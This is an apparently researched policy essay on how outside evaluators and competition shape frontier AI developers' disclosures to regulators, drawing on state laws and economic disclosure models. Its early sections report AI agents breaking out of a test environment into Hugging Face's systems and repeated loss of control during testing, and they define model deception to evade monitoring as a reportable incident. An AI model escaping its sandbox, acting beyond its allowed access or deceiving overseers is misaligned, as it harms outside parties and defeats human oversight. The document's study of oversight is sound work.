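# How competing third-party evaluators affect frontier AI developers' disclosure to regulators

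## What developers report, and who can check it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and the European Union have rules under which these companies tell officials what their models can do, what risks they see and what has gone wrong. New York's rules begin in January 2027. The companies hold nearly all of the evidence behind these reports. Their staff ran the tests, keep the logs and know which results they left out. Officials therefore have to start from what a company gave them when they decide whether to act on a model or an incident.

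One possible remedy is to involve others with relevant information, such as nonprofit testers, auditors, journalists, competing companies and firms whose systems an AI agent has broken into. The question is whether their involvement makes a developer's disclosure more accurate, more complete and quicker to change. Disclosure here means anything a developer tells a regulator or the public about a model's capabilities, risks, safeguards or incidents.

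In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for policy advice. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), shaped the state's law. It found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how this works in practice. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check the claims. The checking is the weaker part so far, and the Carnegie report lists a stronger evaluation ecosystem and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government among the things California still needs.

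### What a developer has to report

Developers were publishing some of these documents before the laws were passed. A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it looks for them and what it will do if it finds them. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue from the evidence that the overall risk is acceptable. While publication was voluntary, it was inconsistent. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety-test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both examples come from *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer that calls for more transparency.

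California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, made much of this practice mandatory. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, the use of third parties to assess risk, security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the dangers of using their models internally. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification.

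Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report contains little that a regulator could use, only basic facts such as a contact route, the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A system card containing the required items is enough. A developer can comply without publishing its tests, and can presumably satisfy the item on evaluators by stating that it used none. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft that required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law has no such requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided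 they describe the kind of material removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, repeats most of this almost word for word. Frameworks and transparency reports are therefore public in both states. Companies send incident reports, and summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models, to a state office, and both states exempt these filings from their public-records laws. New York sets stricter terms for these filings than California does.

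| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination that it happened, or facts enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
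| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
| Annual report with anonymised incident data | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

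When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. A developer in New York cannot extend its deadline by putting off its own conclusion about what happened.

Neither deadline applies to most of what an outsider would call an incident. Both states use the same four-part definition. The first two parts are tampering with or theft of model weights, and loss of control, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test built to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face,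 a company that hosts open-source AI models. California's position was that this did not meet the SB 53 threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Few were satisfied with that result. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). In September, Newsom told state agencies to recommend a wider list of reportable incidents and compulsory outside evaluators (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On November 18, California published a broad set of proposals for legislation (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). These are recommendations, and the 2025 definition still governs what a developer must file.

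Both states also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers face them. The maximum fine for one violation in California is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. If the ban changes what developers write, fear of a public lawsuit is probably a bigger reason than the fine.

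Developers report more to the regulator in the European Union. The AI Act puts duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter sends a model report to the EU AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, before it puts such a model on the market. In the report, the company describes the model, explains why it considers the risk acceptable, documents its tests and safeguards, and attaches any reports from outside evaluators. The full text stays with the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The Act itself recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

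### Who can check a developer's account

California and New York both let any member of the public report a critical safety incident. The state offices that receive these reports must review those from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so an outsider who submits evidence has no assurance that anyone will read it.

A third-party evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its claims. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, divides this work by purpose. Evaluators can re-run or review the developer's own tests ("confirmation"), test the same safety claim with their own methods ("robustness"), or supply expertise and labor that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise may greatly improve the developer's tests, but it doesn't test whether the developer's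 claims are true. A system card that mentions "external testing" could mean any of these.

Outside sources also differ in whether they need the developer's permission, which anyone testing a model before release does. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, works with unreleased models on terms it agrees with the companies. NPR reported that the consultancy Accenture will place staff inside Anthropic with employee-like access. These staff are embedded assessors, meaning evaluators who work inside a developer under an access agreement. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test unreleased models too, mostly by agreement, and can bring knowledge of weapons or intelligence matters that private testers lack. Such evaluators are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs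 the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Demand may soon exceed supply, since Illinois in 2026 passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Other sources don't need the developer's permission, at least once a model is on sale. Benchmark organisations set standard tests and publish scores. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation runs models on puzzles whose solutions it keeps private. Commentators read what developers publish and point out what is missing, as Transformer did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They have ties of their own. Transformer disclosed in the same article that Open Philanthropy is its main funder and that the author's partner works at Google DeepMind. Rival developers have the skill to test each other's models and a motive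 to find fault. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on such tests in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's released models and published the results.

Victims of attacks by AI agents are an unusual case because they never set out to evaluate anything. A victim needs no access agreement, since traces of the intrusion are on its own machines. It can also know something the developer does not, which is rare for other outsiders. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it of the attack.

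### Four meanings of competition

People who hope that competition among these sources will improve disclosure can mean at least four different things by "improve", and a policy that achieves one may not help achieve the others.

When developers choose who assesses them, evaluators compete for clients. This competition may reward leniency as well as speed and skill. It also allows evaluator shopping, where a developer picks among evaluators, or among their results, to get a favourable report.

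Evaluators that compete for credibility or attention depend on people other than the developer. A nonprofit needs a good reputation with funders and officials, and a newsletter needs readers. Both gain by finding something true that the developer left out, though a writer who wants attention can also gain by publishing first, even if the claim is wrong.

Interests are opposed when one informed party gains from revealing what another wants hidden. This does not depend on the number of evaluators. Ten evaluators who all rely on a developer's goodwill for access are not opposed to it, while a single company whose server was breached may be. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that working with unreleased models and receiving free computing gives it reason to keep relations with AI companies "cordial".

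Several evaluators can check the same claim without competing with each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluator has a 30 percent chance of catching a given error in a system card. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of three evaluators would catch it about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). If all three use the developer's own test scripts and miss the same errors, the figure stays near 30 percent. Under a rule that lets each developer choose one auditor from a list of twenty, auditors compete for clients, but only one of them checks each claim.

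### Measuring disclosure from outside

Testing whether competition among evaluators changes what developers tell regulators requires measuring disclosure before and after. Regulators' files would be the obvious source, but they are closed. Most evidence therefore concerns what developers publish, which is an imperfect substitute because a company may tell officials more or less than it tells the public. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. No court has tested that claim. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the company has engaged constructively with the office and has published detailed technical and independent reports.

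Accuracy, meaning whether a disclosure is true, can be measured directly by having someone else test the same model and counting how often the results agree with the developer's published claims, such as a score or a statement that a safeguard blocks a certain kind of request. The Frontier Model Forum advises focusing replication on results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold, and says that replication often finds errors in how the developer ran or scored a test. It also warns that a frontier model's outputs can vary between runs and that an exact copy of the model and procedure is hard to get. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a false claim until someone has ruled out chance and a changed model version. Even a false claim does not mean that the developer broke the law, because there is an exemption for good faith.

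Checking whether a disclosure leaves out anything important is harder, because the reader has to know everything it should have included. For system cards, the statutes provide a rough list of required items, so a reader can mark what is absent. No such list exists for incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), the Attorney General's complaint states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and his office said that the full scope is unknown because the company has not answered its detailed questions.

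Epidemiologists and ecologists use capture–recapture to count cases or animals they cannot all see, and the same method could give a rough estimate of how many incidents a developer has had. If the developer discloses *a* incidents, outsiders find *b* on their own, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. With 12 disclosed, 8 found by outsiders and 4 in common, the estimate is 24, of which 16 are known and 8 are on neither list. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent. If a developer discloses mainly what outsiders have already found, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. If every disclosed incident was already on the outsiders' list, the estimated total equals the length of that list, even if the company knows about many more incidents.

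Responsiveness is how fast a developer makes a disclosure, or corrects one when new facts appear. For a late system card, it is easy to measure as the number of days between the model's release and the publication of its safety results. Incidents are harder to measure. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. But California's legal deadline runs from discovery, and outsiders can usually see only when the incident happened and when the company published, so they can't tell whether the company noticed late or delayed its report. Incidents that nobody ever disclosed have no delay to measure, so the average across known cases makes the industry look faster than it is.

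## When rival sources bring out the truth in theory

Since about 1980, economists have built mathematical models in which an informed party chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker it wants to persuade. Regulators face much the same situation. In most of these models the evidence is verifiable, meaning the informed party can withhold it but cannot fake it. The informed parties are salesmen, company managers and litigants, and none of the results comes from AI. The models are useful because they specify exactly what must be true for an outside source to help, and we can then check whether AI evaluation meets those conditions.

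### Why one developer may reveal everything

Under some conditions, a regulator needs no outside source. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why with the example of a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Each box could hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. Suppose it labels a box "at least six". Buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can't gain from vagueness, so it might as well print the true number.

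The same reasoning applies to a regulator. Suppose models' true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the regulator sets the required level of safeguards equal to its estimate of a model's risk. Safeguards cost money, so every developer wants a low level, and each holds proof of its own model's risk. If the regulator starts by assuming that a silent developer's risk is average, at 5, every developer with a risk below 5 shows its proof to get a lower level. Those that remain silent have risks between 5 and 10, which average 7.5, so the regulator should raise its estimate for silent developers to 7.5. Developers between 5 and 7.5 now do better by showing their proof, the estimate rises again to 8.75, and the process continues until the regulator assumes that a silent developer's risk is 10. Economists call this unravelling. A sceptical regulator follows this reasoning to the end and so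 assumes that withheld evidence is unfavourable to whoever withholds it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for what he called persuasion games, and he gave a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. His seller may report or conceal any piece of data. The seller can always reveal everything, so it will only choose a report that leaves it at least as well off as the full truth would. A buyer who understands the seller's motives is right on average, so the buyer's estimates can't be above the truth on average. Since no report leads to an estimate worse for the seller than the truth, none can lead to a better one without raising the average above the truth. Every report therefore leads the buyer to the right conclusion, even if its wording is vague.

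This result depends on what the buyer knows, not on competition between sellers. The buyer must know which way the seller wants to sway it and what evidence the seller holds, and must be able to check that evidence easily. Grossman deliberately chose a monopolist, because with many sellers it is fairly obvious that the good ones will set themselves apart.

AI regulators may lack even the first kind of knowledge. A developer wants officials to think its model poses little risk, but it also wants investors and customers to think the model is very capable, and a claim about the model's hacking skill affects both impressions. A regulator that misjudges which audience the claim was meant for will suspect exaggeration when it should suspect understatement, or the reverse. The regulator also has to be able to act on its suspicion, because a developer loses nothing by staying silent if officials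 assume the worst and then do nothing. The California office that receives incident reports, for instance, can't itself seek penalties.

Attention is limited too. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the seller holds N pieces of data, but the buyer can take in only k of them. The seller then shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer ran 20 tests and an official has time to study five, the official should expect to see the five that make the model look best. The official learns only that the other 15 look no better than the worst of those five.

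### When the evidence might not exist

Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know," but an official reading a system card cannot check whether the developer has reported everything it knows. If the card contains nothing on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer may have tested for this and disliked the result, or it may never have tested for it.

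Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers who hold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's future earnings. Managers would have little reason to withhold it if investors always assumed the worst from silence, yet they are often reluctant to release it. This reluctance makes sense when investors are unsure whether a manager has a forecast. Silence is then no longer proof of bad news, so managers with bad forecasts can stay silent and investors cannot tell them apart from managers with none.

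On the 0-to-10 scale, suppose that only some developers have proof of their model's risk and that the others can't prove that they lack it. Developers that can prove a risk below some cutoff do so, the rest stay silent, and the regulator estimates a silent developer's risk to be equal to the cutoff. The silent group mixes developers without proof, whose risks average 5, with developers whose proof shows a risk above the cutoff. If *p* is the share of developers that have proof, the cutoff that balances these two groups is 10 × (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*. When half of developers have proof, the cutoff is about 5.9. A developer that knows its risk is 6 therefore stays silent, as does one that knows its risk is 9, and the regulator treats both as 5.9.

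The riskiest models still escape identification when the regulator is fairly sure that developers have evidence. The cutoff is about 7.6 if 90 percent of developers have evidence, and about 9.1 if 99 percent do. Scepticism also harms developers that really have no evidence. At 90 percent, the regulator treats each of them as a 7.6, although their risks average 5.

An outside source can help with this problem without knowing any test results. If it can establish that the developer ran the test, the regulator no longer has to wonder whether a silent developer has no result to disclose, and unravelling resumes. An embedded assessor who saw the test take place could establish this. A law requiring the test would have a similar effect, and California's requirement that large developers summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments has that effect to a small degree.

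Incidents are harder, because no rule can state how many a developer should have had. Until somebody examines a developer's logs, outsiders can't tell whether it knew about an incident and kept quiet or didn't know about it. OpenAI, for example, says it didn't know about the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders who find bad news can also prompt a developer to disclose evidence it already had. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model to cover investors who learn bad news on their own. Managers may then release information showing that matters are less bad than investors fear, which reveals that they had been withholding it. In the earlier case where half of developers have proof, if an outsider proves that one model's risk is at least 5, the regulator's estimate of that risk rises to about 7.9 if the developer stays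 silent. A developer that knows its risk is 6 would have stayed silent before, but now does better by proving it.

### What an opposed source adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their analysis, the parties supply verifiable information. If the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, competition may be unnecessary. Competition is not generally sufficient when the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The decision-maker may then need little prior knowledge or strategic skill.

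Suppose a model's true risk is 6. The developer wants a low safeguard level and can prove any true statement about the risk. Its most helpful statement is that the risk is at most 6. A naive regulator considers anything from 0 to 6 possible and picks the midpoint, 3. A sceptical regulator reasons that the developer would have proved a lower ceiling if it could, and picks 6.

If we add an evaluator that wants a high safeguard level, the true statement that best serves its aim is "at least 6". Only 6 fits both statements, so even the naive regulator arrives at it, without knowing what either party wants or even that they have preferences.

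An evaluator that shares the developer's interest has no reason to prove "at least 6", so it stays silent. The naive regulator therefore stays at 3, however many such evaluators there are. A developer that can choose its own evaluators has an incentive to pick ones that share its interest.

How strongly the interests conflict also matters. Suppose an evaluator wants somewhat stronger safeguards, at a level of 4, but no higher. It can prove "at least 2" to the naive regulator and then stop, which leaves a range from 2 to 6 with a midpoint of 4. Everything it has told the regulator is true, but the regulator still ends up two points too low. An evaluator that worries about safety but also values a cordial relationship with the developer might behave like this without thinking of itself as compromised.

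The evaluator must also be able to find the proof. If it succeeds half the time, the naive regulator reaches 6 in half of cases and stays at 3 in the other half, for an average of 4.5. The models left at 3 get safeguards fit for a much safer model. Three such evaluators working independently would raise the average to about 5.6.

The sceptical regulator picks 6 in all of these cases. So in this example, opposed evaluators most help the regulators who are least able to interpret a developer's report themselves. Real officials probably fall somewhere between naive and sceptical, and experiments on how people interpret silence and judge opposed experts could show where.

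Milgrom and Roberts found one other case in which competition can substitute for knowledge and sophistication, which is when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. This is probably because, if a decision is bad for the parties, at least one of them gains by producing the fact that would improve it. An AI regulator is mostly protecting people outside those parties who have no evidence to produce, so this result offers it little help. In the remaining settings, competition and sophisticated scepticism are enough only in combination.

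### Deciding when neither side has proof

Often neither the developer nor its critics will have conclusive evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that hearing opposed parties still has an advantage. He compared an adversarial procedure, in which two opposed parties put their cases to an arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. The adversarial procedure was strictly better even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof between them and so learn something from a contest that looks inconclusive.

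An AI regulator that relies on its own testing institute resembles the inquisitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is safe, the developer can prove it 90 percent of the time. If it is dangerous, an opposing evaluator can prove it 30 percent of the time. The regulator's institute can establish the truth 60 percent of the time in either case, the average of the developer's and evaluator's rates.

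Both procedures then end without proof in 40 percent of cases. The regulator with the institute has no basis for deciding those cases, so it guesses and is wrong in half of them, or 20 percent of all cases. The regulator that heard both sides can infer that the developer of a safe model would nearly always have supplied proof. Of every 40 cases it sees without proof, 35 involve a dangerous model. It rules against the developer whenever proof is missing and is wrong in only 5 percent of all cases.

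In this example, the whole gain comes from the gap between the 90 and 30 percent chances of finding proof. If each party had a 60 percent chance, silence would be equally likely for safe and dangerous models, and the regulator would have to guess again. The regulator therefore needs a rough idea of which side is better informed. For frontier models, that is usually the developer, so the developer should bear the burden of proof.

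In a working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), Shin added that improving an interested party's information brings increasing marginal returns, while improving the arbitrator's brings no comparable benefit. For AI, this would favour giving opposed evaluators better access over building a bigger government laboratory. The argument has limits, because government institutes have expertise in weapons.

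### When more sources reveal less

In the examples so far, an extra source at worst did nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, showed that, in general, competition can either increase or reduce the information revealed. In their model, the parties, called senders, don't start with evidence. They choose which tests to run, and everyone sees the results.

In slides also titled *Competition in persuasion*, they illustrated the negative case with two drug companies. Each drug has a one-in-five chance of being high quality for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to be high quality. Each company can either reveal for whom its own drug works or reveal nothing. The shares of all consumers who buy each drug are as follows.

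| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

If both reveal nothing, cautious consumers buy neither drug and the companies split the rest. If company 2 alone reveals, it sells to the fifth of consumers for whom its drug works, including the cautious ones. To everyone else, its drug looks worse than the untested one, so the less cautious half of them, 40 percent of all consumers, buy from company 1. Whatever its rival does, each company sells more by revealing nothing. But if the two merged, the combined company would reveal everything, because total sales would rise from 50 to 68 percent of consumers. Blocking the merger would preserve competition but leave consumers knowing less.

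Rival AI developers could end up in the same position. Each might win over cautious customers if a published safety test went well, but avoid such a test because a bad result would send other customers to a rival that had published nothing. It is unknown whether any developer has reasoned this way, but the example shows that rivalry between developers doesn't guarantee more disclosure.

Gentzkow and Kamenica then compared competition with the outcome that the senders would choose if they acted together to maximise their combined payoff, as merged companies would. Competition never leads to a less informative outcome than this, whatever the senders want, if and only if a condition called "Blackwell-connected" holds. It requires that, whatever the others reveal, any single sender can add enough on its own to reach any more informative outcome that is feasible for the group. Each sender must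 therefore be able to supply as much information alone as all of them could together.

The result can be proved by contradiction. If the senders revealed less information than they would have chosen jointly, the more informative outcome would have given them a higher combined payoff, so at least one of them must have preferred it. By the condition, that sender could have produced the more informative outcome alone, and would have done so.

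The two drug companies fail the condition because each can test only its own drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica contrast them with companies that commission trials from a third party, where each batch of patients yields evidence on both drugs. The condition then holds, and a merger would reduce information regardless of demand for the drugs. Rival AI developers resemble the first pair of companies before release, when each can test only its own models. They come closer to meeting the condition once their models are on sale and rivals can test them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in 2025. Independent evaluators fall short of the condition whenever only the developer has some of the relevant evidence, such as internal logs.

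Even where the condition holds, the guarantee is limited. Evidence that is "no less informative" isn't necessarily more informative, because two bodies of evidence may not be comparable. Cybersecurity tests and biological tests, for example, each provide information that the other can't. The result covers only senders that don't randomise their choices. It also assumes that no sender can obscure information from the others, which is doubtful when an official has time to read only some of the reports. Finally, it assumes that senders have no private information when they choose their tests, whereas a developer has often seen how its model behaves before it decides what to test formally.

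*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), a companion paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica, relaxes the assumption that everyone sees the results. Senders see their own results privately and then decide what to pass on in verifiable form. Greater competition still tends to increase the information revealed. But these senders have much more freedom than AI evaluators, because they can run any test they like, including tests whose results depend on what other senders' tests find.

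Competition can increase disclosure even when each sender informs people only about its own product. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models symmetric senders that each disclose information about the quality of their own proposals and compete for one receiver's business. As the number of senders grows, each discloses more aggressively, and in the limit of infinitely many they disclose everything. This could apply to a government department choosing one AI supplier from many. A safety regulator is in a different position because it isn't choosing the best-looking model to buy, and there are only a few frontier developers.

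### How far AI evaluation fits the assumptions

#### Noisy tests

Most of these models treat a piece of evidence as proof. An AI test result is weaker evidence, because an AI system's outputs vary from run to run and anyone who can repeat the test can choose which runs to report. Suppose the true risk is still 6, but each run gives a reading anywhere between 4 and 8 with equal probability. A developer that runs the test three times and reports the lowest reading will report 5 on average. An opposed evaluator that runs it three times and reports the highest will report 7 on average. A regulator that takes the midpoint of the two reports will get 6 on average, which is the true risk.

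The errors cancel only because the two sides ran the test equally often. If the developer runs it 19 times and the evaluator can run it only once, the developer's lowest reading averages 4.2 and the evaluator's reading averages 6, so the midpoint averages 5.1. Although both parties report genuine results and their interests are fully opposed, the estimate still favors the one with more computing power.

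*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models a similar contrast in the courts. Its adversarial court bases its decision on the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence, while its idealised inquisitorial court uses the average of its sample. The adversarial court benefits from the parties' superior information and the inquisitorial court from its own neutrality, and neither is better in every case. This result favours opposed parties less than Shin's does, but it is probably more relevant to AI tests because the model allows for costly and imprecise evidence.

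Demougin and Deffains (2008) also address unequal resources in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*. They find that a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial procedure. But the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas under the adversarial procedure each party's wealth limits what it can spend. A nonprofit evaluator facing a frontier developer is at a similar disadvantage to the poorer party. The regulator could partly remedy this by requiring both sides to hand over every run and taking the average itself, but it would need some way of knowing that it had received them all.

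#### Unverifiable claims

It is much easier to prove that a model can do something dangerous than to prove that it can't. An evaluator can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by getting it to use that capability, and others with the same model can repeat the demonstration. A developer that says its model lacks the capability can only report that its staff tried to elicit it and failed, and someone with a better prompt or more time might succeed. It is similarly hard to prove that a safeguard is secure, because one successful bypass shows that it can fail, however many earlier attempts were unsuccessful.

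In the 0-to-10 example, this means the evaluator's "at least 6" can be verifiable evidence, while the developer's "at most 6" usually can't. A sceptical regulator that accepted only proof would have to assign a 10 to every developer, including the safest. Developers would then gain nothing by sharing their tests, and the unravelling would never start. The regulator can avoid this by judging how hard the developer looked and giving credit for a serious search, but that takes the technical knowledge the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

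Grossman considered sellers whose claims are impractical to verify, and found that warranties can substitute for verification. A car buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down. If the manufacturer offers less than a full guarantee against breakdown, rational buyers will doubt the car's quality. An AI developer could similarly back its safety claims by accepting liability for incidents. The analogy holds only for modest harms, because no company could pay for the worst outcomes. Grossman also assumed that the chance of breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas the chance of an AI incident also depends on what users do.

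When neither side's claims can be checked, opposed interests no longer help the regulator find the truth. If the true risk is 6, the developer might claim that it is at most 2 and a critic that it is at least 9. A regulator that averages the two figures gets 5.5, which is close to the truth only by luck, and each side can shift the average by exaggerating more. A regulator that disbelieves both learns nothing. Outside claims of doubtful truth may also lead the informed party to disclose less. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024) modelled a manager whose investors also receive outside news that may be real or fake, and found that the manager discloses less when such news is present.

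#### Evaluators who gain from alarm

Evaluators that profit from alarming people, as developers sometimes complain and as some critics do, can still help a regulator if their evidence is verifiable. Their interest opposes the developer's, which gives them a reason to look hard for what the developer left out. In the 0-to-10 example, the evaluator that kept the naive regulator from being misled wanted a high safeguard level regardless of the truth.

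The closest model of such an evaluator comes from finance. Gao and Lu (2024) studied an investor who may find evidence about a company, takes a position in its shares, discloses some or all of the findings, and then closes the position. Unlike Dye's managers, who can exploit the market's uncertainty about whether they have evidence, the investor always discloses the initial evidence despite that uncertainty. This is probably because the investor can bet on a rise or a fall, and so can profit from good news as well as bad.

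An evaluator that benefits only from alarming results has a reason to withhold reassuring ones. This does limited harm if the developer has the same results and wants to publish them. It does more harm when the developer can't supply them, such as when only the evaluator has run the test. The regulator may then require expensive safeguards for a model that doesn't need them.

Missing context is a subtler problem. Gao and Lu's investor may also receive evidence that helps people interpret the first finding, and can choose whether to share it. An AI evaluator could truthfully report that a model completed a dangerous task without mentioning that it succeeded once in 200 attempts, or that its safeguards were switched off. The developer has a strong incentive to supply the missing detail, provided it knows how the evaluator ran the test. If the evaluator keeps its methods private to stop developers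 from training their models to pass, the developer may be unable to respond, and the regulator will have only the evaluator's account.

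## Whether outside information adds to or replaces a developer's own reporting

Outside evaluators can change what a developer volunteers even before those evaluators publish anything. A developer that expects others to find its bad results might publish them first. Or it might publish less, because officials have less reason to be suspicious of its silence when they know outsiders are looking and have reported nothing. Economists call this second response crowding out. If it were strong enough, adding an evaluator could leave a regulator knowing no more than before.

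### When a firm volunteers less

Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, added an outsider, such as a financial analyst, newspaper or credit-rating agency, to Dye's model of managers who may or may not hold evidence. The outsider may discover the manager's information, and it truthfully publishes whatever it finds. Investors value the firm based on what is public. As in Dye's model, the manager discloses news above a cutoff and withholds anything worse.

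The outsider's effect on the cutoff depends on what kind of information it tends to find. If it mostly finds things the manager already knows, its silence suggests that the manager knows nothing either. A manager who hides bad news then draws less suspicion, so managers disclose less. If the outsider mostly finds things the manager doesn't know, it would probably have reported something by now if the manager were uninformed. Investors therefore suspect that a silent manager is hiding something, and managers disclose more. Frenkel and colleagues call this increase "crowding in."

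In this model, the outsider's effect on disclosure depends on two probabilities. Let *g*ᵢ be the chance that the outsider finds the information when the manager has it, and *g*ᵤ the chance when the manager doesn't. The firm discloses less than it would with no outsider if (1 − *g*ᵤ) / (1 − *g*ᵢ) is above 1, and more if it is below 1. If the two chances are equal, the outsider doesn't change how much the firm discloses.

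On the previous section's 0-to-10 risk scale, when half of developers have proof and there is no outside evaluator, developers with proof disclose risks up to 5.9 and stay silent above that. If an evaluator reveals the risks of half of the developers with proof and none of those without it, only a third of the remaining developers have proof. The earlier formula then gives a cutoff of about 5.5, so remaining developers with proof of risks between 5.5 and 5.9 no longer disclose them. If the evaluator instead reveals only the risks of half of the developers without proof, two-thirds of the remaining developers have proof and the cutoff rises to about 6.3.

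Crowding out does the regulator little harm in this example. A developer that stops volunteering has a risk of at most 5.9, and the regulator treats it as a 5.5, so the regulator is off by at most 0.4 points. But the outsider also exposes half of the informed developers with risks between 5.9 and 10, all of which the regulator previously treated as 5.9. The regulator's average squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight, falls by about 12 percent.

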